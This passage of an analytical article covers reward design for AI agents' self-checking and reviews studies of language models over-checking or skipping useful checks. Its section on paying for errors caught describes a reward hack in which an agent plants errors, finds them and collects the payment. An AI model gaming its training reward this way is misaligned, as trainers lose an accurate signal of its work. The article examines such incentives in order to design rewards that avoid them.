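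Ma and colleagues then added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool. Qwen2.5-VL called the tool more often, both on questions it would have got wrong without it and on those it would have got right. It corrected more wrong answers but also changed more right answers to wrong ones, and the quality of its corrections improved only modestly. The bonus changed little for Qwen3-VL, which had already trained with the tool.

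In both studies the condition worked as designed, since a wrong answer earned no bonus. But the condition couldn't separate the questions where a call helped from those the model would have answered correctly without one.

### Paying for errors caught

Suppose the trainer gives no reward for running a check and a reward of 20 for each error it finds. This encourages the agent to check the drafts most likely to be wrong. In the repeated-check example, the first check finds an error 14% of the time, so it earns 2.8 on average. If the first check finds nothing, a second earns only about 1.0 on average.

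Even so, the agent gains 3.9 + 1.0 = 4.9 from the second check, which is more than the check costs, so it runs one check too many. Any payment above about 1.9 per error has this effect. A payment of 80, the full value of catching an error in this example, counts the benefit twice.

A worse problem arises if the agent also writes the draft. It can plant an obvious error, run a check that finds it, remove it and collect 20. After paying 4 for the check, it is 16 better off and can repeat this. The agent learns nothing from the flag about the original draft, which is still wrong with probability 0.2. Keeping the payment below the cost of a check doesn't prevent this, because the agent can plant several errors and find them all with one check.

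If careless drafts followed by many corrections earn more reward than careful drafts, ordinary training will gradually favour carelessness, even if the agent doesn't plan it.

One possible remedy, based on potential-based shaping, is to score the current draft at −20 for each error it contains. Planting an error then lowers the agent's score by 20 and removing it raises the score by 20, so the agent gains nothing by doing both. But the trainer would have to know about every error when it appears, including those that no check ever finds, and a trainer who knew that would hardly need the agent to check.

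It is easier to separate the roles so that the agent that earns the payment can't alter the draft before checking it. The trainer must also confirm that each reported error is real, or the agent can earn money from false alarms.

### Paying for accurate verdicts

A trainer can ask the agent to state whether its draft is right or wrong and reward it for a correct verdict. Unlike a reward for catching errors, this also rewards the agent for recognising a correct draft. But the agent can earn this reward most easily where a check is least useful.

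Suppose an agent earns 10 for a correct verdict on its own draft. If the draft has a 2% chance of being wrong (p = 0.02), the agent earns 9.8 on average by declaring every draft right without checking. At p = 0.5, it earns only 5 on average by guessing. An agent that can choose its tasks, or make its drafts easier to judge, will therefore prefer drafts whose verdict is easy to guess.

Paying the agent for a correct verdict after every check has much the same effect as a fixed bonus. In the repeated-check example, the agent's verdict is right 94% of the time after the first check and more than 99% of the time after a second and third clean check. If each correct verdict pays 3, a needless third check earns almost the full 3 on average, so the agent runs up to three checks.

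Rewarding the agent once, for its final verdict, removes that incentive but creates a subtler one. To be right most often, an agent should call a draft wrong only when the probability of error, p, is above 0.5, but in the running example it should revise whenever p is above 0.238. If the noisy check from earlier, with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, flags a draft with p = 0.1, p rises to 0.44. The agent should then revise the draft, even though "right" is still the best verdict.

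This check is worth nothing to an agent rewarded only for its verdict, because the agent would give the same verdict after a flag or a pass. The check is worth 3.35 for deciding whether to revise. The trainer could reduce this mismatch by weighting the two kinds of wrong verdict by the harm each does, but that requires knowing the loss, the repair rate and the damage rate.

### Limits and one-time bonuses

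A trainer can also limit how often the agent earns a bonus. If only the first check on a draft earns the bonus of 3, the agent in the repeated-check example runs that check, as it would have done anyway, and then stops. On easy drafts it may run one needless check, but raising the bonus can't make it run a second. The trainer must define what counts as one draft, or the agent can split its work to collect more first-check bonuses.

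The bonus that Kim and colleagues tested was already of this type, because it rewarded only the first zoom in each attempt. It still led the model to use the tool in every attempt.

Kim and colleagues also tested a rule with two limits. The model earned a bonus for using the tool on a question only while its rate of tool use on that question was below a target, and it lost reward for calls beyond a maximum. They report the same trend as with the simpler bonus. A target like this is meant to keep a model from abandoning a tool, but it stays the same whether or not a question needs the tool.

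A simple limit on the number of checks prevents the worst over-checking. With a bonus of 4 or more in the repeated-check example, lowering the limit from ten checks to one raises the net value per draft from −17 to 7.2, the best possible result. But a limit that suits one task can be too low for another. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the agent should run up to five checks, and a limit of one would lower the net value by about 463 per draft.

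Gao and colleagues instead limited the reward for each step. Their *Clip* rule subtracts a threshold from the step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step lowers the total reward if it scores below the threshold and otherwise has no effect. A model therefore can't gain reward by adding steps. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip alone and 31.4% with Clip and Delta together, compared with 30.6% for the outcome reward. If the threshold is too high, even a useful check lowers the reward.

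### Paying for checks that were needed

The rules so far depend on what the agent did or whether it succeeded. A trainer could instead base the reward on whether the check made a difference, by comparing the result with and without it. For future work, Ma and colleagues suggest rewarding a check that corrects an answer the model would have got wrong and penalizing one that spoils an answer it would have got right.

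A trainer could add 20 to the reward for each repair and subtract 20 for each spoiled draft, which avoids rewarding checks that change nothing. But on average this adds a fifth of the check's value to an outcome reward that already includes all of it, so the benefit is counted 1.2 times. In the repeated-check example, the agent would value the second check at 4.7 instead of 3.9 and run it.

Penalising checks that turn out to be unnecessary can do more harm. The first check in the example leaves the final result unchanged in 888 drafts out of 1,000, yet it is worth running. If the trainer deducted 9 each time a check made no difference, the average penalty would be 8.0, more than the check's net value of 7.2, so the agent would never check. A trainer should judge a check by what the agent knew before running it.

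The trainer also has to find out what would have happened without the check, which normally means running the agent again. One comparison isn't enough if the agent's answers vary from run to run.

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the extra runs by using tasks where they already know which tool call is needed. For example, they rotate or flip a document, so the right call is the one that restores it. For zooming, they use images in which the relevant object's position is already recorded.

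The reward for zooming depends on how well the chosen region covers the object. Missing part of the object counts ten times as much as including too much background. Half of the reward comes from the best call in the attempt, so repeating a good call earns nothing more. The other half comes from the call that the model names in its answer, so the model can earn this half only by recognising which call was useful.

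Dong and colleagues found that this reward didn't work well alongside a reward for correct answers, because the models often went back to reasoning without the tools. They therefore split training into two stages, first rewarding accurate tool calls and then only correct answers in the right format. In the second stage, the model typically used the tools more and more, even though it was no longer rewarded for using them. Removing the reward once the skill was learned also worked in the video-editing study.

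A trainer could adapt this to checking by planting errors in some drafts and rewarding the agent for finding them. The agent couldn't increase its reward by adding errors of its own, because the trainer would know which errors were planted. But the agent would see more errors in training than in use. If it learned to expect an error in half of all drafts, it would check too much after training, unless a later stage of training gave it drafts with the usual number of errors.

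The table compares the rules in the repeated-check example, where the agent should run one check. Each rule adds its payment to an outcome reward that already subtracts the full cost of checking.

| Payment | Most checks on one draft | Main distortion | What the trainer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for every check | 3 | Needless checks | The right bonus for each kind of task |
| 3 for every check, with repayment at the end | 1 | None, if the outcome reward is right | When each attempt ends |
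| Step scores minus their average | 1 | None, if each step gets credit for the attempt's total | Every step score in the attempt |
| Each check's gain in decision value | 2 | Counts the benefit twice | The true error probability after each result |
| Progress, measured by a prover | Depends on the prover | Ignores errors that the prover would fix itself | The right answer, and which prover to use |
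| 3 for every check, if the final answer is right | 3 | Needless checks on easy work | Whether the final answer is right |
| 20 for every error caught | 2, or more with planted errors | Rewards planting errors | Which errors are real, and who made them |
| 3 for every accurate verdict | 3 | Favours work that is easy to judge | Whether each draft is right |
| 3 for the first check only | 1 | A needless check on some easy drafts | What counts as one draft |
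| 4 or more for every check, up to a limit | The limit | Too many checks on easy work, too few when stakes are high | The right number of checks for each task |
| 20 for every repair, −20 for every spoiled draft | 2 | Counts part of the benefit twice | The result with and without the check |
| −9 for every check that changes nothing | 0 | Prevents worthwhile checks | The result with and without the check |

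## Whether language models check when it pays

In everyday work, nobody knows exactly what a check was worth, so it is hard to judge whether a language model should have run it. Researchers can instead invent tasks in which they state every probability, fee and loss, and then calculate the best decision.

Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 tasks for *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*. In each, a model works with unreliable partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on a partner, test the partner or pay for a safer alternative. The tasks are short enough for a program to go through every possible choice and result and find the choice with the lowest expected cost.

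In one task, a partner has three jobs to do, and the first and third need the same skill. For each job, the model can delegate to the partner, which is free and shows whether the partner succeeds, or buy a backup that always succeeds but shows nothing about the partner. If the partner succeeds at the first job, it has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the third. The model loses 12 if the third job fails, so delegating it has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. The backup costs 3.5, so the model should delegate. If the partner fails the first job, the expected loss from delegating the third rises to 5.88, so the model should buy the backup.

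Without seeing the first job's result, a model would expect to lose 3.94 by delegating the third job, so it would buy the backup for 3.5. If it sees the first job succeed, which happens 72% of the time, it delegates the third job at an expected loss of 3.18. If it sees the first job fail, it buys the backup. The expected cost of the third job is then 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.5 = 3.27, so seeing the first result is worth 0.23, even though it didn't come from a separate test.

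### Needless tests

In 74 of the tasks, the model first decides whether to pay for a test of one of two partners. Testing is the best choice in 42 of them, and skipping it is best in the other 32.

| Model | Needless tests (of 32) | Needless tests with no value at all | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Tasks with all three decisions right (of all 324) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.9% |
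| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 2 | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 6 | 4 | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 8 | 5 | 56.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 12 | 8 | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 15 | 0 | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 18 | 2 | 62.3% |

Together, the seven models bought a test in 108 of the 224 cases where it was not worth the fee (48%) and skipped it in 21 of the 294 cases where it was (7%). In 61 of those 108 needless tests, the result could not have lowered later costs, so the test had no value. The other 47 had some value, but less than the fee.

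In one of those 47 cases, an archive team can test a junior source for a fee of 0.30. The test lowers the expected cost of later decisions by only 0.046, so buying it raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to about 10.262. Sol skipped the test and the other six models bought it. Gemini's test came back positive and its remaining decisions were all optimal, so someone who looked only at how the task ended would not have noticed that buying the test was a mistake.

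An agent that followed the criterion would buy this test only with a bonus of at least 0.254. For the 61 worthless tests, the bonus would have to cover the whole fee. The benchmark offered no bonus, and Chu and Huang did not investigate why the models tested so much. One possible cause is training with a reward that does not penalize checking.

A general preference for information doesn't explain the needless tests. In 15 other tasks, the best first choice has a slightly higher immediate cost but reveals something useful about a partner. In one, a model planning a trip can use one adviser's route at an expected cost of 1.860, or reserve two advisers' routes at 1.837. Reserving both shows only that at least one route worked, so the model learns less about each adviser. Using one route costs 0.023 more now but saves 0.624 later.

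Sonnet and Haiku both reserved the two routes, although both had paid 0.30 in the archive task to save 0.046. Across the 15 tasks, Sonnet made the best first choice once, Haiku never did, and Sol did every time. Seven of these tasks also have a version in which the model can buy the information as an explicit audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, but when it could get the same kind of information by dividing the work differently, it never did. Sonnet seems to have responded more to being offered a check than to the check's value.

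In the 74 testing tasks, one partner may later be replaced, and 107 of the 108 needless tests were of the partner who would stay. A test of that partner stays relevant for longer. The models' choices may reflect this longer relevance but not whether the result would change any decision.

These results concern decisions under written rules, whereas a model deciding whether to test its own code has to estimate the probabilities and costs itself. Chu and Huang also ran each task only once per model, and the share of needless tests depends on the fees they chose. But Sol's results show that at least one current language model can decide almost perfectly when it knows the rules.

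### Why a low correction rate doesn't prove over-checking

Reasoning models often check earlier steps in the long chains of thought they write before answering. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied these checks on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems, using four openly available models: Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

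Long and colleagues split each solution into steps and had GPT-5 label them. It first picked out the steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning, often a third or more of the total. It then separated changes of strategy from *rechecks*, in which the model tests a result it already has. Finally, it judged whether each recheck had found and corrected an error, and about 85% to 95% had not.

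GPT-5's labels seem fairly reliable. A human expert labelled 1,000 of the same steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The share of rechecks that corrected an error was 11.2% by the expert's labels and 11.4% by GPT-5's.

Even a check that corrects an error only once in 20 times is worth running if each correction avoids a loss of more than 20 times the check's cost. In the running example, a perfect check breaks even when it flags one draft in 20. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the same check, flagging drafts at the same rate, would be worth ten times its cost.

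At the rates Long and colleagues found, rechecking is worthwhile only if each correction avoids a loss about 7 to 20 times as great as the effort of a recheck. A recheck may take only a few sentences, so this threshold is easy to meet if a wrong answer does much harm.

An average correction rate can also combine worthwhile checks with wasteful ones. Suppose 90% of an agent's checks each have a 1% chance of correcting an error, and the other 10% each have a 41% chance. The average correction rate is 5%. If each correction saves $100 and each check costs $4, running all the checks gains an average of $1 per check. The agent would gain 3.7 times as much in total by running only the second group, because each check in the first group saves an average of $1 and costs $4. Most of this agent's checks are therefore over-checking, even though running all of them is better than running none.

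The labels also leave out some of what determines a recheck's value. GPT-5's instructions put rechecks that missed a real error in the same category as those that confirmed a correct result, so the "85% to 95%" figure includes some failed checks of wrong work. Those failures point to a low detection rate rather than a low probability of error. Counting every correction as a wrong answer avoided would overstate the value of rechecking, because some corrected errors might not have affected the final answer, or the model might have noticed them later anyway.

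A better sign of over-checking is that, for all four models, the share of reflective steps was highest on MATH500, which has easier problems. An agent that checked according to how likely it was to be wrong would probably check more on harder problems. The comparison isn't decisive, because rechecking an easy problem may also take fewer tokens.

### What happens without the rechecks

Long and colleagues also suppressed rechecks in three of the models, on five sets of problems, and measured the effect. When a small classifier detected a sentence that began a recheck, the system inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that the result needed no further checking. The model then usually moved on to the next step.

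The researchers compared interrupting every recheck with interrupting only some. For the selective version, they first collected 10,000 past rechecks, about 70% of them unnecessary. When the model began a new recheck, the system looked up the 30 most similar past ones and interrupted the model only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary.

| Model | Change in length, all rechecks interrupted | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length, some interrupted | Change in accuracy (points) |
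|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −11.4% | −1.4 | −8.6% | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | −11.0% | −2.5 | −7.8% | −0.9 |
| QwQ-32B | −12.7% | −1.7 | −8.9% | +0.6 |

All three models were less accurate without any rechecks, so the rechecks had some value as a group. For Qwen3-8B, removing them saved 1,290 tokens per problem and lost 1.39 right answers per hundred problems. That is about 93,000 tokens saved for each right answer lost, or the length of eight average solutions. The figure was about 7.5 solutions for QwQ-32B and 4.5 for the DeepSeek model. Eight solutions' worth of tokens doesn't seem like much for a right answer, and a user who values one at more than that should prefer all the rechecks to none.

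The selective version kept at least 70% of the savings, and average accuracy changed by less than a point in either direction, so most of the rechecks it removed were not worth their tokens. This result is better evidence of over-checking than the correction rate, and it agrees with what Wei and colleagues found when they cut off reasoning after the correct answer had appeared. Changes this small could easily be due to chance, but the DeepSeek model's loss of 0.9 points may be real.

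Long and colleagues state in their abstract that their method saves up to 20.3% of tokens. They got that figure with Qwen3-8B on MATH500 by interrupting every recheck, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The selective version saved 16.8% with the same model and benchmark, and accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

When the inserted sentence said only that there was no need to check, the model sometimes started the same check again and the system interrupted it again, in a loop. Telling the model to go on to the next step worked better.

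### Verifying or thinking longer

The experiments so far compare checking with not checking, but an agent could also use its spare tokens to do better work in the first place. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared these two uses of tokens in a small model, Qwen3-4B.

The model first attempted each problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens. In the verified versions, it then had to run at least two checks on its answer, keep the answer if they passed, and repair it otherwise. The selective version used a trained classifier to predict which attempts verification would repair. The alternative was a single attempt with a limit of 8,192 tokens and no verification.

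| Problems | Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Right answers spoiled (share of all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Short attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | 0% |
| MATH500 | Short attempt, always verified | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| MATH500 | Short attempt, selectively verified | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| MATH500 | Long attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | 0% |
| GSM8K | Short attempt | 93.4% | 1,180 | 0% |
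| GSM8K | Short attempt, always verified | 93.4% | 2,932 | 1.3% |
| GSM8K | Short attempt, selectively verified | 94.5% | 1,335 | 0% |
| GSM8K | Long attempt | 94.5% | 1,157 | 0% |

On MATH500, always verifying raised accuracy by 16.5 percentage points over the short attempt and used 3,812 more tokens per problem. Raising the limit instead gained 17 points with only 811 more tokens. Selective verification scored 0.3 points higher than the long attempt, a difference that could be chance, and used 1,980 more tokens.

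Most of the gain from verification came from attempts that had run out of tokens. On MATH500, 45% of short attempts hit the token limit, and only 12% of those were right. Verifying them raised their accuracy to 49%. Among finished attempts, 98.2% were already right, and always verifying lowered that to 97.8%. Much of the apparent benefit of checking may therefore have come from having extra tokens to finish the problem.

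This also explains why the selective version worked. It takes no extra work to see whether an attempt hit its limit, and hitting it raises the probability of error from about 2% to 88%. A simple classifier that used this and a few similar features scored 75.9%, almost as high as the 76.3% for a 1.7-billion-parameter language model in the same role.

On GSM8K, the selective version verified only 3% of attempts. Using the longer limit took slightly fewer tokens, because fewer attempts ended without an answer and needed another call to extract one. None of the policies verified the long attempt, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking it would still have been worthwhile.

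Dip and colleagues also had the model verify every answer on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%, and token use more than doubled. Verification repaired about 1.8 answers per hundred and spoiled 5.9. The model changed about 7.5% of its wrong answers to right ones and 7.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because it started with more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones, its repair rate would have had to be more than three times its spoiling rate for accuracy to improve.

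### When the budget is too small

An agent with a fixed budget can also use it up before delivering anything, as in the video-editing study. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) looked for the budget at which extra steps start to help. They gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports and varied the budget from 250 to 42,000 tokens, counting each input token as about a sixth of an output token because input tokens are cheaper.

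One system answered in a single call. The other planned its search for evidence, drafted an answer and ran the draft through a checker, which checked sources, arithmetic and units but had no access to the right answer. With a large enough budget, this second system could also repair a rejected draft or write another.

| Token budget | Single call | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or 500 | 0% | 0% |
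| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

The extra steps hurt at 1,000 tokens and helped from 1,500 upwards. The problem at 1,000 was planning, not checking, because the system used up its budget on the plan and almost never produced a draft to check.

Checking can't explain the lead at 1,500 tokens either. At that budget the system could write only one draft and make no repairs, so rejecting the draft could not lead to a better answer. The check therefore had no value there by the criterion, and the lead must have come from the better search or from chance differences between drafts. Repairs became possible at 3,000 tokens, yet the lead stayed between 3 and 5 points from 1,500 tokens upwards. Repairs may have helped at the larger budgets, but Nolasque and colleagues did not test planning without checking, so their results can't show by how much.

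### Giving models the probabilities

A model might check its work at the wrong times because it misjudges the probabilities, or because it doesn't work out what follows from them. If misjudging the probabilities is the main problem, supplying them should help a lot.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested this first with a guessing game. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The model can choose a box at once or look inside one or more first, but each look multiplies the prize's value by a factor such as 0.8. Suppose the probabilities for the three boxes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Choosing the most likely box at once is worth 0.6 on average. The model should look first if the factor is 0.8, because looking is then worth 0.74, but it should choose at once if the factor is 0.5, because looking is then worth at most 0.45.

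Qwen3-8B matched the paper's reference policy in 23% of games without the probabilities and in 94% with them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the reference policy's 0.649. This shows that a small model can use probabilities well when it can reason before acting. When it had the probabilities but couldn't reason first, it matched the policy in only 20% of games. The 23% result isn't evidence that the model ignored information it had, because no player could have followed the policy reliably without the probabilities.

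The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks, where the probabilities were estimates. In one, the model answered factual questions and could look up a document first, though doing so reduced its reward. Giving the model its estimated chance of being right without the document raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. In another, the model had to write code to read a file in an unknown format, and could run tests to discover the format. Giving it probabilities for each format, guessed from the file's name, raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240.

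On the factual questions, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Most of that gap must have been overconfidence, since the model answered only 23% of questions correctly without a document. Ding and colleagues used a separate set of questions to correct the confidence estimates, which reduced the gap to 3 points. The uncorrected estimates would have understated the value of looking things up.

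Supplying the probabilities also changed what models learned in training. Ding and colleagues trained the model on the coding task with a reward that included a penalty for tests. Without the probabilities, it learned to always run a test before its first attempt, even when an attempt carried a smaller penalty than a test. A model that received the probabilities during training adjusted its testing to the penalties and earned a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the model without them. Both trained on the same files, so the model without the probabilities could in principle have learned the link between file names and formats on its own.

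Chu and Huang got a less encouraging result. In 24 of their tasks, they told the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partners, given everything that had happened so far. Across the seven models, they could compare 396 decisions made with and without this help after the same events. The help corrected 18 decisions and introduced 10 errors. Haiku accounted for six of the corrections and five of the errors, and even Sol made one new error.

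Qwen3.8 27B had the largest measured gain, getting all three decisions right in 20 of the 24 tasks instead of 12. Most of that gain came from giving a valid answer more often, not from making better choices. Among the 39 decisions where it gave a valid answer both times, only two improved.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Ding and colleagues' models lacked the probabilities, while Chu and Huang's could already calculate them from the rules. Chu and Huang also gave this help only in tasks about contracts, disclosure and similar choices, not in the 74 tasks where models bought needless tests. In those 74 tasks, a model that knew the exact probabilities would still have had to work out whether a test result could change its decision.

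A system can do that calculation for the model. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that weighs the expected gain from asking a user a question against the effort of answering it. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules. Its advantage was largest where questions took a lot of effort to answer. Deciding whether to ask a user has the same form as deciding whether to check finished work, though the two tasks differ.

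### Agents at work

An agent that uses tools can check its work against the world instead of against its own reasoning. After booking a room, for example, it can look up the booking instead of trusting the success message. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested such checks on tasks where the reported result could differ from the actual one. Checking lowered the rate of incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points over 144 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 18 to 38). On tasks where only part of the work had succeeded, it lowered the rate by 52 points, though over just 27 pairs.

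At 28 corrections per hundred checks, a check is worth running if an incorrect claim is more than about 3.6 times as bad as having to run the check. But the tasks were designed to include misleading reports, which are presumably rarer in ordinary use. The benefit also varied between models, since checking helps less when a model makes fewer mistakes.

These were controlled experiments, as were Wang and colleagues' tests of memory checks. Dip and colleagues used public test problems and do not claim to have validated their method in a live product. There is good evidence that several models buy needless tests when the rules are explicit, and fairly good evidence that some reasoning models recheck more than they need to on mathematics. But neither finding shows how often agents check too much or too little when they work for real users, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than on a test.

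A company that runs such agents could measure this by skipping a random share of checks and comparing the results. Suppose a check lowers the share of wrong work from 5% to 2%. The company would need roughly 600 tasks with the check and 600 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would also need a reliable way to find out later which work was wrong. It should start with tasks where a mistake does little harm.
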